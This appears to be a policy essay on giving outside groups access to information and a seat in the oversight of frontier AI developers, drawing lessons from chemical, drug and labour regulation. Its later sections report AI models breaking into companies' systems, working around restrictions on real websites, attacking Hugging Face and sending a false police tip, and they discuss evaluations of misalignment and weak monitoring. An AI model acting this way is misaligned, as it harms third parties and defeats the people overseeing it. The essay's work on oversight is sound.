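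The two state laws may not last. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a long moratorium on state AI laws, but that December President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the bill does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

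A federal law could also be stronger than the state laws it replaced. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would override state laws but also place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government stop the release of an unsafe model. That would restore roughly the power that New York gave up, but nationwide.

### The company's own inspectors

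SB 53 and the European code both make developers write their own safety rules. This resembles enforced self-regulation, an idea Braithwaite developed from research on the drug industry. For *Corporate Crime in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1984), he interviewed 131 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Australia, Mexico and Guatemala, and found that many of the larger companies had in-house inspectors who were more thorough than the government's. One company told its staff to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, while its own inspectors could ask anyone anything and expect a full answer.

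*Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes a medical director who suspected a scientist of running ten trials of a drug instead of a hundred and inventing the other ninety results. The director could quietly check how many animals had left the store and how much of the drug the scientist had used. A government inspector would have needed luck to get this information, and an inspector's questions might have prompted the scientist to pour the unused drug down the sink.

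This evidence comes from executives describing their own companies, which they had reason to flatter, but it is plausible that insiders can find out more than outside inspectors. The weakness of internal inspectors is that a manager with a production target can overrule them. Enforced self-regulation tries to keep their knowledge while removing that weakness. The state approves the firm's rules, and an independent compliance group inside the firm enforces them. The group's director must tell the state whenever management overrules the group, or face prosecution. The state also audits the group and can punish the firm for breaking its own rules.

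California adopted only part of this scheme. Developers write the rules, and the state can penalise a developer that breaks them, but nobody has to approve them first. A developer that promises to stop work when a model reaches some dangerous capability therefore takes a legal risk that a rival with vaguer rules avoids. It can also loosen its rules later if it publishes the change and its reasons within thirty days. Ayres and Braithwaite had warned that firms would write rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, so they wanted the state to approve the rules and public interest groups to comment on them.

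Europe comes closer, because the AI Office receives the frameworks and can decide that one falls short of the Act, though a developer doesn't need its approval before releasing a model. Neither system requires a head of safety to tell the state if they are overruled. Both protect employees who report a danger, but the burden of coming forward falls on the individual.

Ayres and Braithwaite worried about the cost of approving a separate set of rules for every company, which is less of a problem with half a dozen frontier developers than with thousands of factories. But the official who approves a framework would need to know what a good one looks like, and most of the people who might know that about frontier AI work for the developers.

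### The chemical industry's promise

Voluntary commitments have been tested most thoroughly in the American chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, not least because a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes containing over a hundred management practices, and made it a condition of membership. The codes specified which procedures firms had to have but let them choose their own targets. A firm could meet the requirement to cut waste by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Members graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone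 for failing.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme using data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took the toxic emissions that American plants must report by law, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with what they would expect for its size and line of business. Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme, and membership did not make them improve any faster. In the simpler analyses members improved more slowly than non-members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

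The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and progress sped up after 1990, but the acceleration came from firms outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards non-members. If so, it partly protected its members from that attention.

The best evidence for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, concerns accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per hundred plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Matching members with similar non-members gave a smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents prevented per hundred plants, but even that reduction would have saved $180 million a year. However, *Does industry self-regulation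 reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that plants owned by members emitted 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants, at a time when the average plant was cutting its emissions by 4 per cent a year.

These findings fit together if firms keep the promises that are in their own interest. An explosion destroys the company's plant, kills its workers and makes the news. Routine emissions mostly harm people downwind, who may never know. On this reading, a frontier AI developer would need little outside pressure to stop its model from embarrassing paying customers, but much more to guard against harm to strangers that nobody could trace back to it.

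King and Lenox explain Responsible Care's failure on pollution in a similar way. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch depend on the fish, whereas chemical companies had joined together to protect a shared reputation. An association can protect a reputation by changing what people think, without changing what its members emit. Responsible Care seems to have succeeded in protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the damage one chemical company's accident did to others grew after a major industry crisis, then shrank once the industry had set up its own institution.

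The association made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, expecting outside auditors to fix the problem. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* credits research by King and Lenox with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents either. One possible reason is that the codes prescribed procedures, so an auditor could confirm that a firm had a waste reduction plan while its emissions stayed the same.

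King and Lenox thought that self-regulation probably needed sanctions from "informed outsiders", and their best example was nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its critical assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Plant managers knew that their colleagues' criticism could lead to a legal order. Cunningham (1994) had examined Responsible Care from Australia in *Policing Pollution* and concluded that a tripartite approach would regulate the chemical industry more effectively.

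### Promises about AI

AI developers have been making voluntary promises since at least July 2023, when seven of them signed commitments at the White House on testing, security and disclosure. Others joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored sixteen signatories on public evidence that they had kept their promises. The average score was just over 50 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, the average was 17 per cent and eleven companies scored zero. Some of the eleven may have had good security that they chose not to describe, but neither the researchers nor the public could distinguish that from having done nothing.

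The White House accord of September 2026 is more specific. According to Stan, each signatory has agreed that by 31 December it will hire its external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed.

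Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the fullest account of how the accord would work. According to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), each company will review its own risks, outside auditors and evaluators will check the work, and the board will independently review the auditors' reports. Zuckerberg called it a start the whole industry could agree on. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

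The first deadlines are still weeks away, so nobody can say yet whether the companies will keep these promises. The accord shares the main features of Responsible Care after 2005: each company sets its own standards, hires the auditor that checks it, and has the results sent to its own directors. The accord neither requires companies to publish the auditor's findings nor limits the risk they may take. It has two advantages over Responsible Care. White House attention may act as an informal threat of regulation, and a company that falls behind will be easier to spot among only six signatories.

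The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security has a broader membership but commits its signatories to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

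Developers can also withdraw promises. For years, Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, even if no other company paused. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be true, and if so, the promise was hardest to keep in the conditions it was meant for, when a model was dangerous and rivals were close behind. SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it lets a developer revise its own framework.

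### Private governance without campaigners

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes private oversight with no role for adversarial groups. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Participation would be voluntary, but it would protect developers from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Ball argues that a single government regulator would be too slow. Developers now update models almost weekly, and legal thresholds based on computing power went out of date when developers found that they could make models much more capable by training them further after the main run.

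The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, so that governments could learn which approach worked. They could also pass safety information between developers, who might break competition law if they exchanged it directly. Ball includes safeguards to stop certifiers from competing for business by being lenient.

There is a good case for this. Specialists whom developers trust might see more than a regulator would, as Braithwaite's company inspectors did, and they would not need to file lawsuits to impress donors. The industry is also small. King and Lenox point out that a company as big as DuPont loses so much from a bad reputation that it gains by improving the industry even if smaller firms contribute nothing. Frontier developers are in roughly the same position, since a disaster involving one company's model would probably lead to regulation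 of them all.

The main objection is that certification would not align developers' interests with the public's. The developer that releases first collects most of the gain, while everybody shares the risk. If a model contributed to a pandemic, the damage would exceed anything the company could pay, so the threat of lawsuits gives it too little reason to be careful. Ball's scheme weakens that threat further by ruling out some lawsuits. King and Lenox noted that membership of Responsible Care could serve as informal insurance, because a firm could cite it after an accident as proof that it had not been negligent. Private governance would make this insurance formal, and its value to the public would depend entirely on how strict the certifiers were.

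The nuclear example does not settle the matter in Ball's favour. King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced competition in nuclear power, so a plant that shut down for repairs did not lose its market to a rival. Frontier developers face the opposite situation, as Anthropic's explanation for dropping its pause shows. A certifier that told a developer to wait six months would be asking it to give up its lead, and the developer could switch to another certifier.

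### What a third party would have to repair

The most basic failure is that developers largely set the standards they are judged by. In California a developer chooses its own thresholds, and under the accord it chooses its own minimum controls. Once those are set, even an honest regulator or auditor can only check whether the developer did what it said, so someone with different interests would need to challenge the choices when the developer makes or loosens them.

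A regulator may also know about a breach and do nothing, particularly if its government sees AI as a race. The inspection trials measured the effect of inspections that took place, so they don't show what happens when an agency stops inspecting. Where the law allows only public officials to enforce it, nobody else can act on the breach.

Secrecy makes both problems harder to detect. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on frontier models, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that safety frameworks should draw on "broad stakeholder input" (Fortune, 2026). Yet in September a coalition of outside groups was still asking to see the administration's framework for reviewing models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that the government's own reviews need public oversight, and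 that members of Congress need the framework to write a law. Outsiders who cannot see the framework cannot tell how strict the reviews are.

Auditors hired by developers would fix this only if someone other than the developer could read their reports and act on them. A campaign group might do so if it had the reports and understood them, but it would still not know about dangers the developer had missed.

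## Access to what the regulator knows

The first right of tripartism gives a public interest group access to everything in the regulator's files. Most of that information comes from the firms, so the right is worth little unless firms keep records and report them honestly and on time, and the group understands them well enough to act. The largest tests of these conditions are laws that require firms to publish information. Such laws give a group less than tripartism would, because they cover only the figures that the law names, but we can learn a good deal from them about where information is lost between the firm and the people who want to use it.

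### Toxic emissions on the public record

The US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after the Bhopal leak. A manufacturing plant with ten or more full-time employees must report every year how much of each listed chemical it released into the air, water and land, if it made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of that chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant in a public database. The inventory sets no limit on emissions. Plants may estimate their releases, for example from the amount of a chemical they bought, so the figures are often calculated rather than measured.

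The first release, in June 1989, surprised investors. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that polluting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in value that day, relative to how their shares would normally have moved given the rest of the market. Journalists were also more likely to write about a company the more pollution it had reported. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the forty companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Investors' reaction may have caused this, though these companies may also have had the cheapest cuts still to make.

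Total reported emissions fell by nearly half in the inventory's first decade. It is hard to say how much of this the inventory caused, because it covered the whole country at once and Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. Some of the fall was also not real. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that up to 40 per cent of the decline in Massachusetts could have come from plants that dropped below the reporting threshold and stopped filing.

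Drinking water offers a cleaner test. In the late 1990s American water suppliers began having to give their customers a yearly report on contamination, but only the larger suppliers had to mail it to every home. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and found that having to mail the report cut breaches of the water rules by 30 to 44 per cent. The regulator already knew about these breaches. The suppliers improved because their customers were now likely to know too. This is the best evidence here that opening a regulator's files to the public can change what a firm does.

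Access to a regulator's files doesn't help if the files are wrong. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared plants' reports to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory with readings from the agency's own air monitors and found that the monitors often showed no matching drop when plants reported large cuts. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Invented or guessed numbers tend not to follow this pattern, and neither did the plants' figures for lead and nitric acid, two heavily regulated chemicals. The cause could be fraud or just careless estimates, but either would have misled a group relying on the inventory.

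Some people living beside the plants took their own measurements. After a long chemical leak at a refinery in Rodeo, California, in 1994, a lawyer for the residents commissioned a cheap air sampler made from a plastic bucket, a small pump and a bag whose contents a laboratory can test for dozens of gases. *Community Environmental Policing* (O'Rourke and Macey, 2003) studied the "bucket brigades" that followed and concluded that they could reduce emissions and hold plants accountable for leaks. In Norco, Louisiana, bucket samples were part of a campaign that ended in 2002 with Shell offering to buy the homes nearest its plant.

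But officials could easily dismiss the residents' samples. A bucket catches a few minutes of air, usually when the smell is worst, whereas most air quality standards set an average for a day or a year. *Buckets of Resistance* (Ottinger, 2010) describes regulators in Louisiana rejecting alarming results on these grounds. The residents had better information than the regulator about the worst moments, but no rule applied to it. In 2015 the EPA moved closer to the residents' position by ordering oil refineries to measure benzene along their fences, and it publishes the results.

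### Drug trials that never reported

A database of emissions also can't show what a plant left out. The drug industry had a worse version of this problem. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials. The agency had judged 38 of them positive, and the companies had published all but one of those. Of the other 36, the companies had published 3 as negative and 11 in a way that made them look positive, and had left 22 unpublished. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94 per cent of the trials had succeeded, while the regulator knew that the figure was 51 per cent.

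Registration deals with this by making companies announce a trial before its results are known. A 2007 law requires sponsors of most drug and device trials in the United States to enter them in a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must normally add the results within a year of collecting the main data. The penalty for failing to do so can exceed $10,000 a day. If the results are missing, anyone can see that from the register.

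*Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) covers 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9 per cent of them on time and 63.8 per cent overall. Drug companies did better than universities and hospitals, and on-time reporting had not improved since mid-2018. The same research group ran a website that named every overdue trial and listed the fines the government could have charged.

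The government charged none of them. The FDA sent its first formal notice of non-compliance in April 2021, more than thirteen years after the law passed, and by the end of 2024 it had sent only a handful and had not fined anyone. Most sponsors that got even a preliminary letter then filed their results, so difficulty does not explain how rarely the FDA acted. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds many trials and could withhold its money, did little better. The US health department's inspector general checked 72 NIH-funded trials with results due in 2019 or 2020 and found that 35 had reported on time, 12 late and 25 not at all.

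Researchers outside government could therefore identify thousands of breaches from their desks, but the regulator took no action on most of them. It already had all the information it needed, so better information would not have helped.

Frontier AI lacks the register's practice of listing tests in advance. Developers choose which safety tests to describe in their reports. If they had to list their planned tests before a model finished training, outsiders could at least notice when a result was missing.

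### Who sees what at a frontier developer

The laws in California and the European Union have begun to fill the regulators' files, but little in those files reaches anyone else.

| | Public | Regulator | Embedded evaluator | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Published version | Published version in California; the EU's AI Office receives the framework directly | Published version, and some evidence of how staff apply it | Same as the public |
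| Incident reports | What the developer announces; anonymised yearly summaries from California, starting in 2027 | Reports of incidents serious enough to meet the legal definition | Logs and transcripts within the agreed scope | Same as the public |
| Risk assessments | Redacted version, if the developer publishes one | Summary of risks from internal use in California; a report on each new model in the EU | Private version, at Anthropic | Same as the public |
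| Unreleased models | What the developer announces | Little by right, though Britain's AI Security Institute tests some by agreement | Selected models or internal tools | Same as the public |

A campaign group has access only to what the public can see. In California this is deliberate, since SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of risk from developers' internal use of their models from the state's public records law. Tripartism would expand a group's access most for these two kinds of document. The group could then better tell careful developers from careless ones, and would have less reason to oppose both.

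A right to see the regulator's information is also worth little if developers report their incidents to each other instead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. It is modelled on the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Austin (2026) points out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the stockbrokers' body works only because a federal agency supervises it, and that the AI version would have no such supervisor.

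### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Until 2026, outside assessors mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses too much, because a model can do harm during training or internal use, and because many risks depend on the developer's own procedures. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack arose well before outside testing would normally have begun.

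Earlier contracts also let the developer decide whether assessors could publish their work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's agreements, under which assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and submitted their work for written approval before publishing it. Anything an assessor learned by using an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information.

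In September 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access much closer to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and desks. A month later OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors.

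Both companies chose their own evaluators. Anthropic has published criteria for the choice, including that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable things to screen for, but the power to approve individuals also allows OpenAI to keep out an assessor it finds awkward.

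OpenAI's outside assessors have much less access than its employees. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests, and describes this as "not comparable" to an employee's access. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of them seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards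 exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Anthropic has given up more control over publication than OpenAI has. METR can publish without Anthropic's consent, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, although the company can insist on removing certain sensitive findings. OpenAI's assessors also control their own reports, but with more exceptions. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and to delay publication. Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that embedding assessors was supposed to expose. Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way.

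METR, Apollo Research and Transluce can all state publicly when a redaction has affected their conclusions. This does much to limit the damage from redactions, because readers can tell that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. Transluce will also list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Its full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is also Transluce's last avenue for complaints about redactions. Transluce's terms do not provide for sending the full report to any public authority.

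Delay can matter as much as redaction when a company updates its models every few weeks. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report covered the models that existed on 15 July, but Anthropic had newer ones by the time the reviews came out on 20 October and 5 November.

Access also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny having dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and say former colleagues are now afraid to do what had been normal a month earlier. This is their own account of a disputed dismissal. If they are right about the fear, an assessor with every contractual permission could still learn much less, because the useful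 hints usually come from someone who mentions a problem nobody had asked about.

### What the evaluators found

METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report is the first test of what a reviewer can add by reading the internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from that version, without using employee-like access. They worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication, but Anthropic did not block the review or redact any of it.

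Anthropic had concluded that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, not because they trusted the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

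A member of the public who read the published report would have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. The reason matters more than the conclusion because models are becoming more capable, and a safety case that relies on what they cannot do gets weaker with each release.

The November review had much deeper access and concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's public report put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. It gave a best estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated the figure as 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),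 METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The published wording was accurate but left readers with a more reassuring impression than the evidence supported. A third party with access to the file can close this kind of gap. However, this evidence comes from a single developer that volunteered for the scrutiny and had just promised more openness. A developer with something worse to hide might have used the veto.

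The second test concerns events that Anthropic itself had missed. In July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems in three incidents. The models were taking part in cybersecurity tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search, of 481 million transcripts, which found nothing else as serious.

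Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, and it did so because someone outside the company was about to read the records. The polluters De Marchi and Hamilton studied never faced such a review, because the EPA accepted their estimates without checking them.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it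 "unacceptable".

A right to see the regulator's files would not have helped the Philadelphia police, because Anthropic did not know about the tip for most of those two months and so had nothing to report. Even if it had known, it probably would not have had to report the tip, since California's duty covers only incidents that involve death, injury or a marked increase in catastrophic risk. The police could not have found out on their own either, because a false tip from a model looks like a false tip from anyone else. A resident of Norco, by contrast, could smell the leak and take an air sample with a bucket. Outsiders who monitor AI therefore depend much more on the developer's own logs than those who monitor pollution depend on the plant's, and they need someone who wants to find problems to search those logs.

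### Secrets that are dangerous or valuable

Tripartism in its full form would open the regulator's files to every member of the civil society group, and this would be reckless for frontier AI. A full account of how a model failed a test on biological weapons might help somebody build one, and a description of how to get round a developer's safeguards would mainly help people who want to do so. Anthropic gives these reasons, along with the commercial sensitivity of details such as computing power and training, for showing evaluators material it won't publish. Rivals and foreign governments would gain from the commercial secrets. Developers would also have a reason to write less down if they knew every campaign group would read it.

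In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works with the evaluator METR, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts, because nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. Developers' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Publication would let rival companies copy what works, which is hard for them to arrange in private, and let scientists who don't stand to profit from faster AI development join the debate. It would also let everyone judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack explained its methods but left out the prompts and code.

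These positions are closer than they look, because much of what the public lacks is neither dangerous nor a trade secret. Knowing that a developer may have crossed its own warning threshold does not help anyone build a weapon. Facts about safeguards are harder to handle. If a company's monitoring is weaker than it appears, the public has a strong interest in knowing that, but the information would also be useful to anyone planning to evade the monitoring.

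Other industries have handled such cases by giving some people more information than others. The law behind the Toxics Release Inventory lets a company keep a chemical's identity secret if it can justify the secrecy to the EPA. A doctor who needs the name to treat a patient can still get it by signing a confidentiality agreement, or immediately in an emergency. Accident plans at chemical plants raised a fear closer to the one about AI. In the late 1990s, plants had to describe the worst accident they could have, and the FBI warned that putting these descriptions online would help terrorists choose targets. The government put them in federal reading rooms instead, where a visitor could look up ten plants a month and take notes but not copies. This is slow and inconvenient for campaigners, but residents can still find out what might happen at a nearby plant.

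It also matters who decides what is redacted. When the European Medicines Agency began publishing companies' trial reports in 2016, it let the companies propose redactions on commercial grounds but made the final decision itself. In the first year it accepted about a quarter of the proposed redactions. Companies evidently ask for far more secrecy than they can justify to someone else. No public authority makes the final decision on redactions at Anthropic or OpenAI.

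A similar system for frontier AI could have three tiers. The first would be public and contain the developer's conclusions, its thresholds and whether it had met them. The second would give vetted researchers the supporting evidence. The third would restrict the most dangerous material, such as the details of tests for weapons-related capabilities, to the regulator and a few security-cleared representatives of public interest groups. This access would be enough for much of what tripartism is meant to do, because a representative can challenge a weak test with the regulator without publishing it, and courts can hear secret evidence in private.

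Each cleared representative is another possible leak and another target for spies, though the developers have already accepted this risk with evaluators. A more serious drawback is that a representative who cannot tell the members what is in the file cannot prove to them that a compromise was a good one. Members who don't know what their leaders know will also find it hard to tell which leaders to replace. The right that METR and Apollo Research negotiated would help, because a representative could at least say in public that the file contained something important, that the law kept it secret, and whether the regulator had acted on it.

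## A seat where rules and agreements are negotiated

The second right of tripartism is a seat in the negotiations, because a representative who has read the regulator's files can use them only if the people making the decision have to listen. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a nursing home where the food reaches the residents cold. The residents are consulted if the inspector asks what they think and then settles the matter with the owner. Their council has a seat if it attends the meeting, hears what the owner offers and can answer before the others agree. It has a vote if the inspector and the owner need its consent.

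Tripartism gives the group a seat but no vote. The group can go to court after the negotiations, and Ayres and Braithwaite thought nobody would take it seriously without that power. A group with a seat can also make the regulator's job easier. An inspector who has to punish a firm can stay on good terms with its managers by pointing out that the group would otherwise sue. In a nursing home, once everyone has agreed on a way to keep the food hot, the residents can check it at every meal, while the inspector comes back once a year.

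### Splitting the difference

Ayres and Braithwaite's bargaining arithmetic can be stated generally. Suppose the firm asks for a standard d below the legal standard, the group asks for one k above it, and the agency asks for the legal standard itself. If the firm and the agency bargain alone and split the difference, they settle at d/2 below the legal standard.

Suppose the firm asks for d below the legal standard and the group asks for k above it. The agency might act as an umpire and let the firm and the group split the difference, which puts the outcome (k − d)/2 from the standard. This is closer than the bargain without the group if |k − d|/2 < d/2, which is true when k is between 0 and 2d. Or the agency might keep bargaining, so that the outcome is the average of all three positions. The outcome is then closer if |k − d|/3 < d/2, so the group can ask for up to 2.5d above the standard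 before its presence moves the outcome further away. The table uses a legal standard of 100 and a firm that asks for 80, which would give 90 without the group.

| Group asks for | Firm and group split the difference | Average of firm, agency and group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 93.3 |
| 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 140 | 110 | 106.7 |
| 150 | 115 | 110 |
| 160 | 120 | 113.3 |

These figures are for a group as powerful as the firm. If the group's position counts for only a quarter as much as each of the others, a demand of 120 moves the outcome from 90 to 93.3, which recovers only a third of what the regulator gave away. A group this weak would have to demand more than 270 to do any harm.

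The arithmetic also treats the firm's demand as fixed. A firm that expects the group to ask for 120 could ask for 60 instead of 80, and splitting the difference would then give 90 again. Exaggeration is harder when each side has to defend its demand with evidence, so a group that has seen the files can better resist this tactic.

A bigger difficulty is that the calculation needs a legal standard to measure from. People writing a new rule have only a statute's broad aims, which are not precise enough to measure a compromise against. Most of the evidence about seats comes from rule-writing, so it can show whether a group changed the text but seldom whether the change brought it closer to what the legislature wanted.

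### Half the votes at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that writes treaties on working conditions, has given employers and workers votes since 1919. Each of its more than 180 member states sends four delegates to an annual conference: two from the government, one for employers and one for workers. The government must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' organisations and unions. Delegates vote as individuals, so a worker can vote against their own government. A new treaty, called a convention, needs two-thirds of the votes. If a government sends only an employer or only a worker, that delegate may speak but not vote.

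These votes can change a text. In 2005 a convention on work in the fishing industry received 288 votes to 8, but it failed because employers abstained and the total fell one short of the quorum. Two years later the conference voted 437 to 2 to adopt a new version that let countries with weak institutions phase in some of the duties. Workers got their convention, but employers had used their votes to make it more flexible, so giving every group a vote also strengthens those that would prefer no rule.

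A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and a government that voted for one can still decline to ratify. The average convention has fewer than fifty ratifications. By 2020 every member of the International Labour Organization had ratified the convention on the worst forms of child labour, but the United States has ratified only fourteen conventions.

Unions and employers can also bring complaints against governments at the ILO, where a committee of government, union and employer representatives has heard thousands of cases about the freedom to form unions. The ILO relies mainly on publicity and persuasion to get governments to comply. It first used its strongest power in 2000, when it called on other members to review their relations with Myanmar over forced labour. Employers can obstruct this work. In 2012 they refused to agree on a list of countries to examine because of a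 dispute about the right to strike, so the responsible committee examined no individual cases that year.

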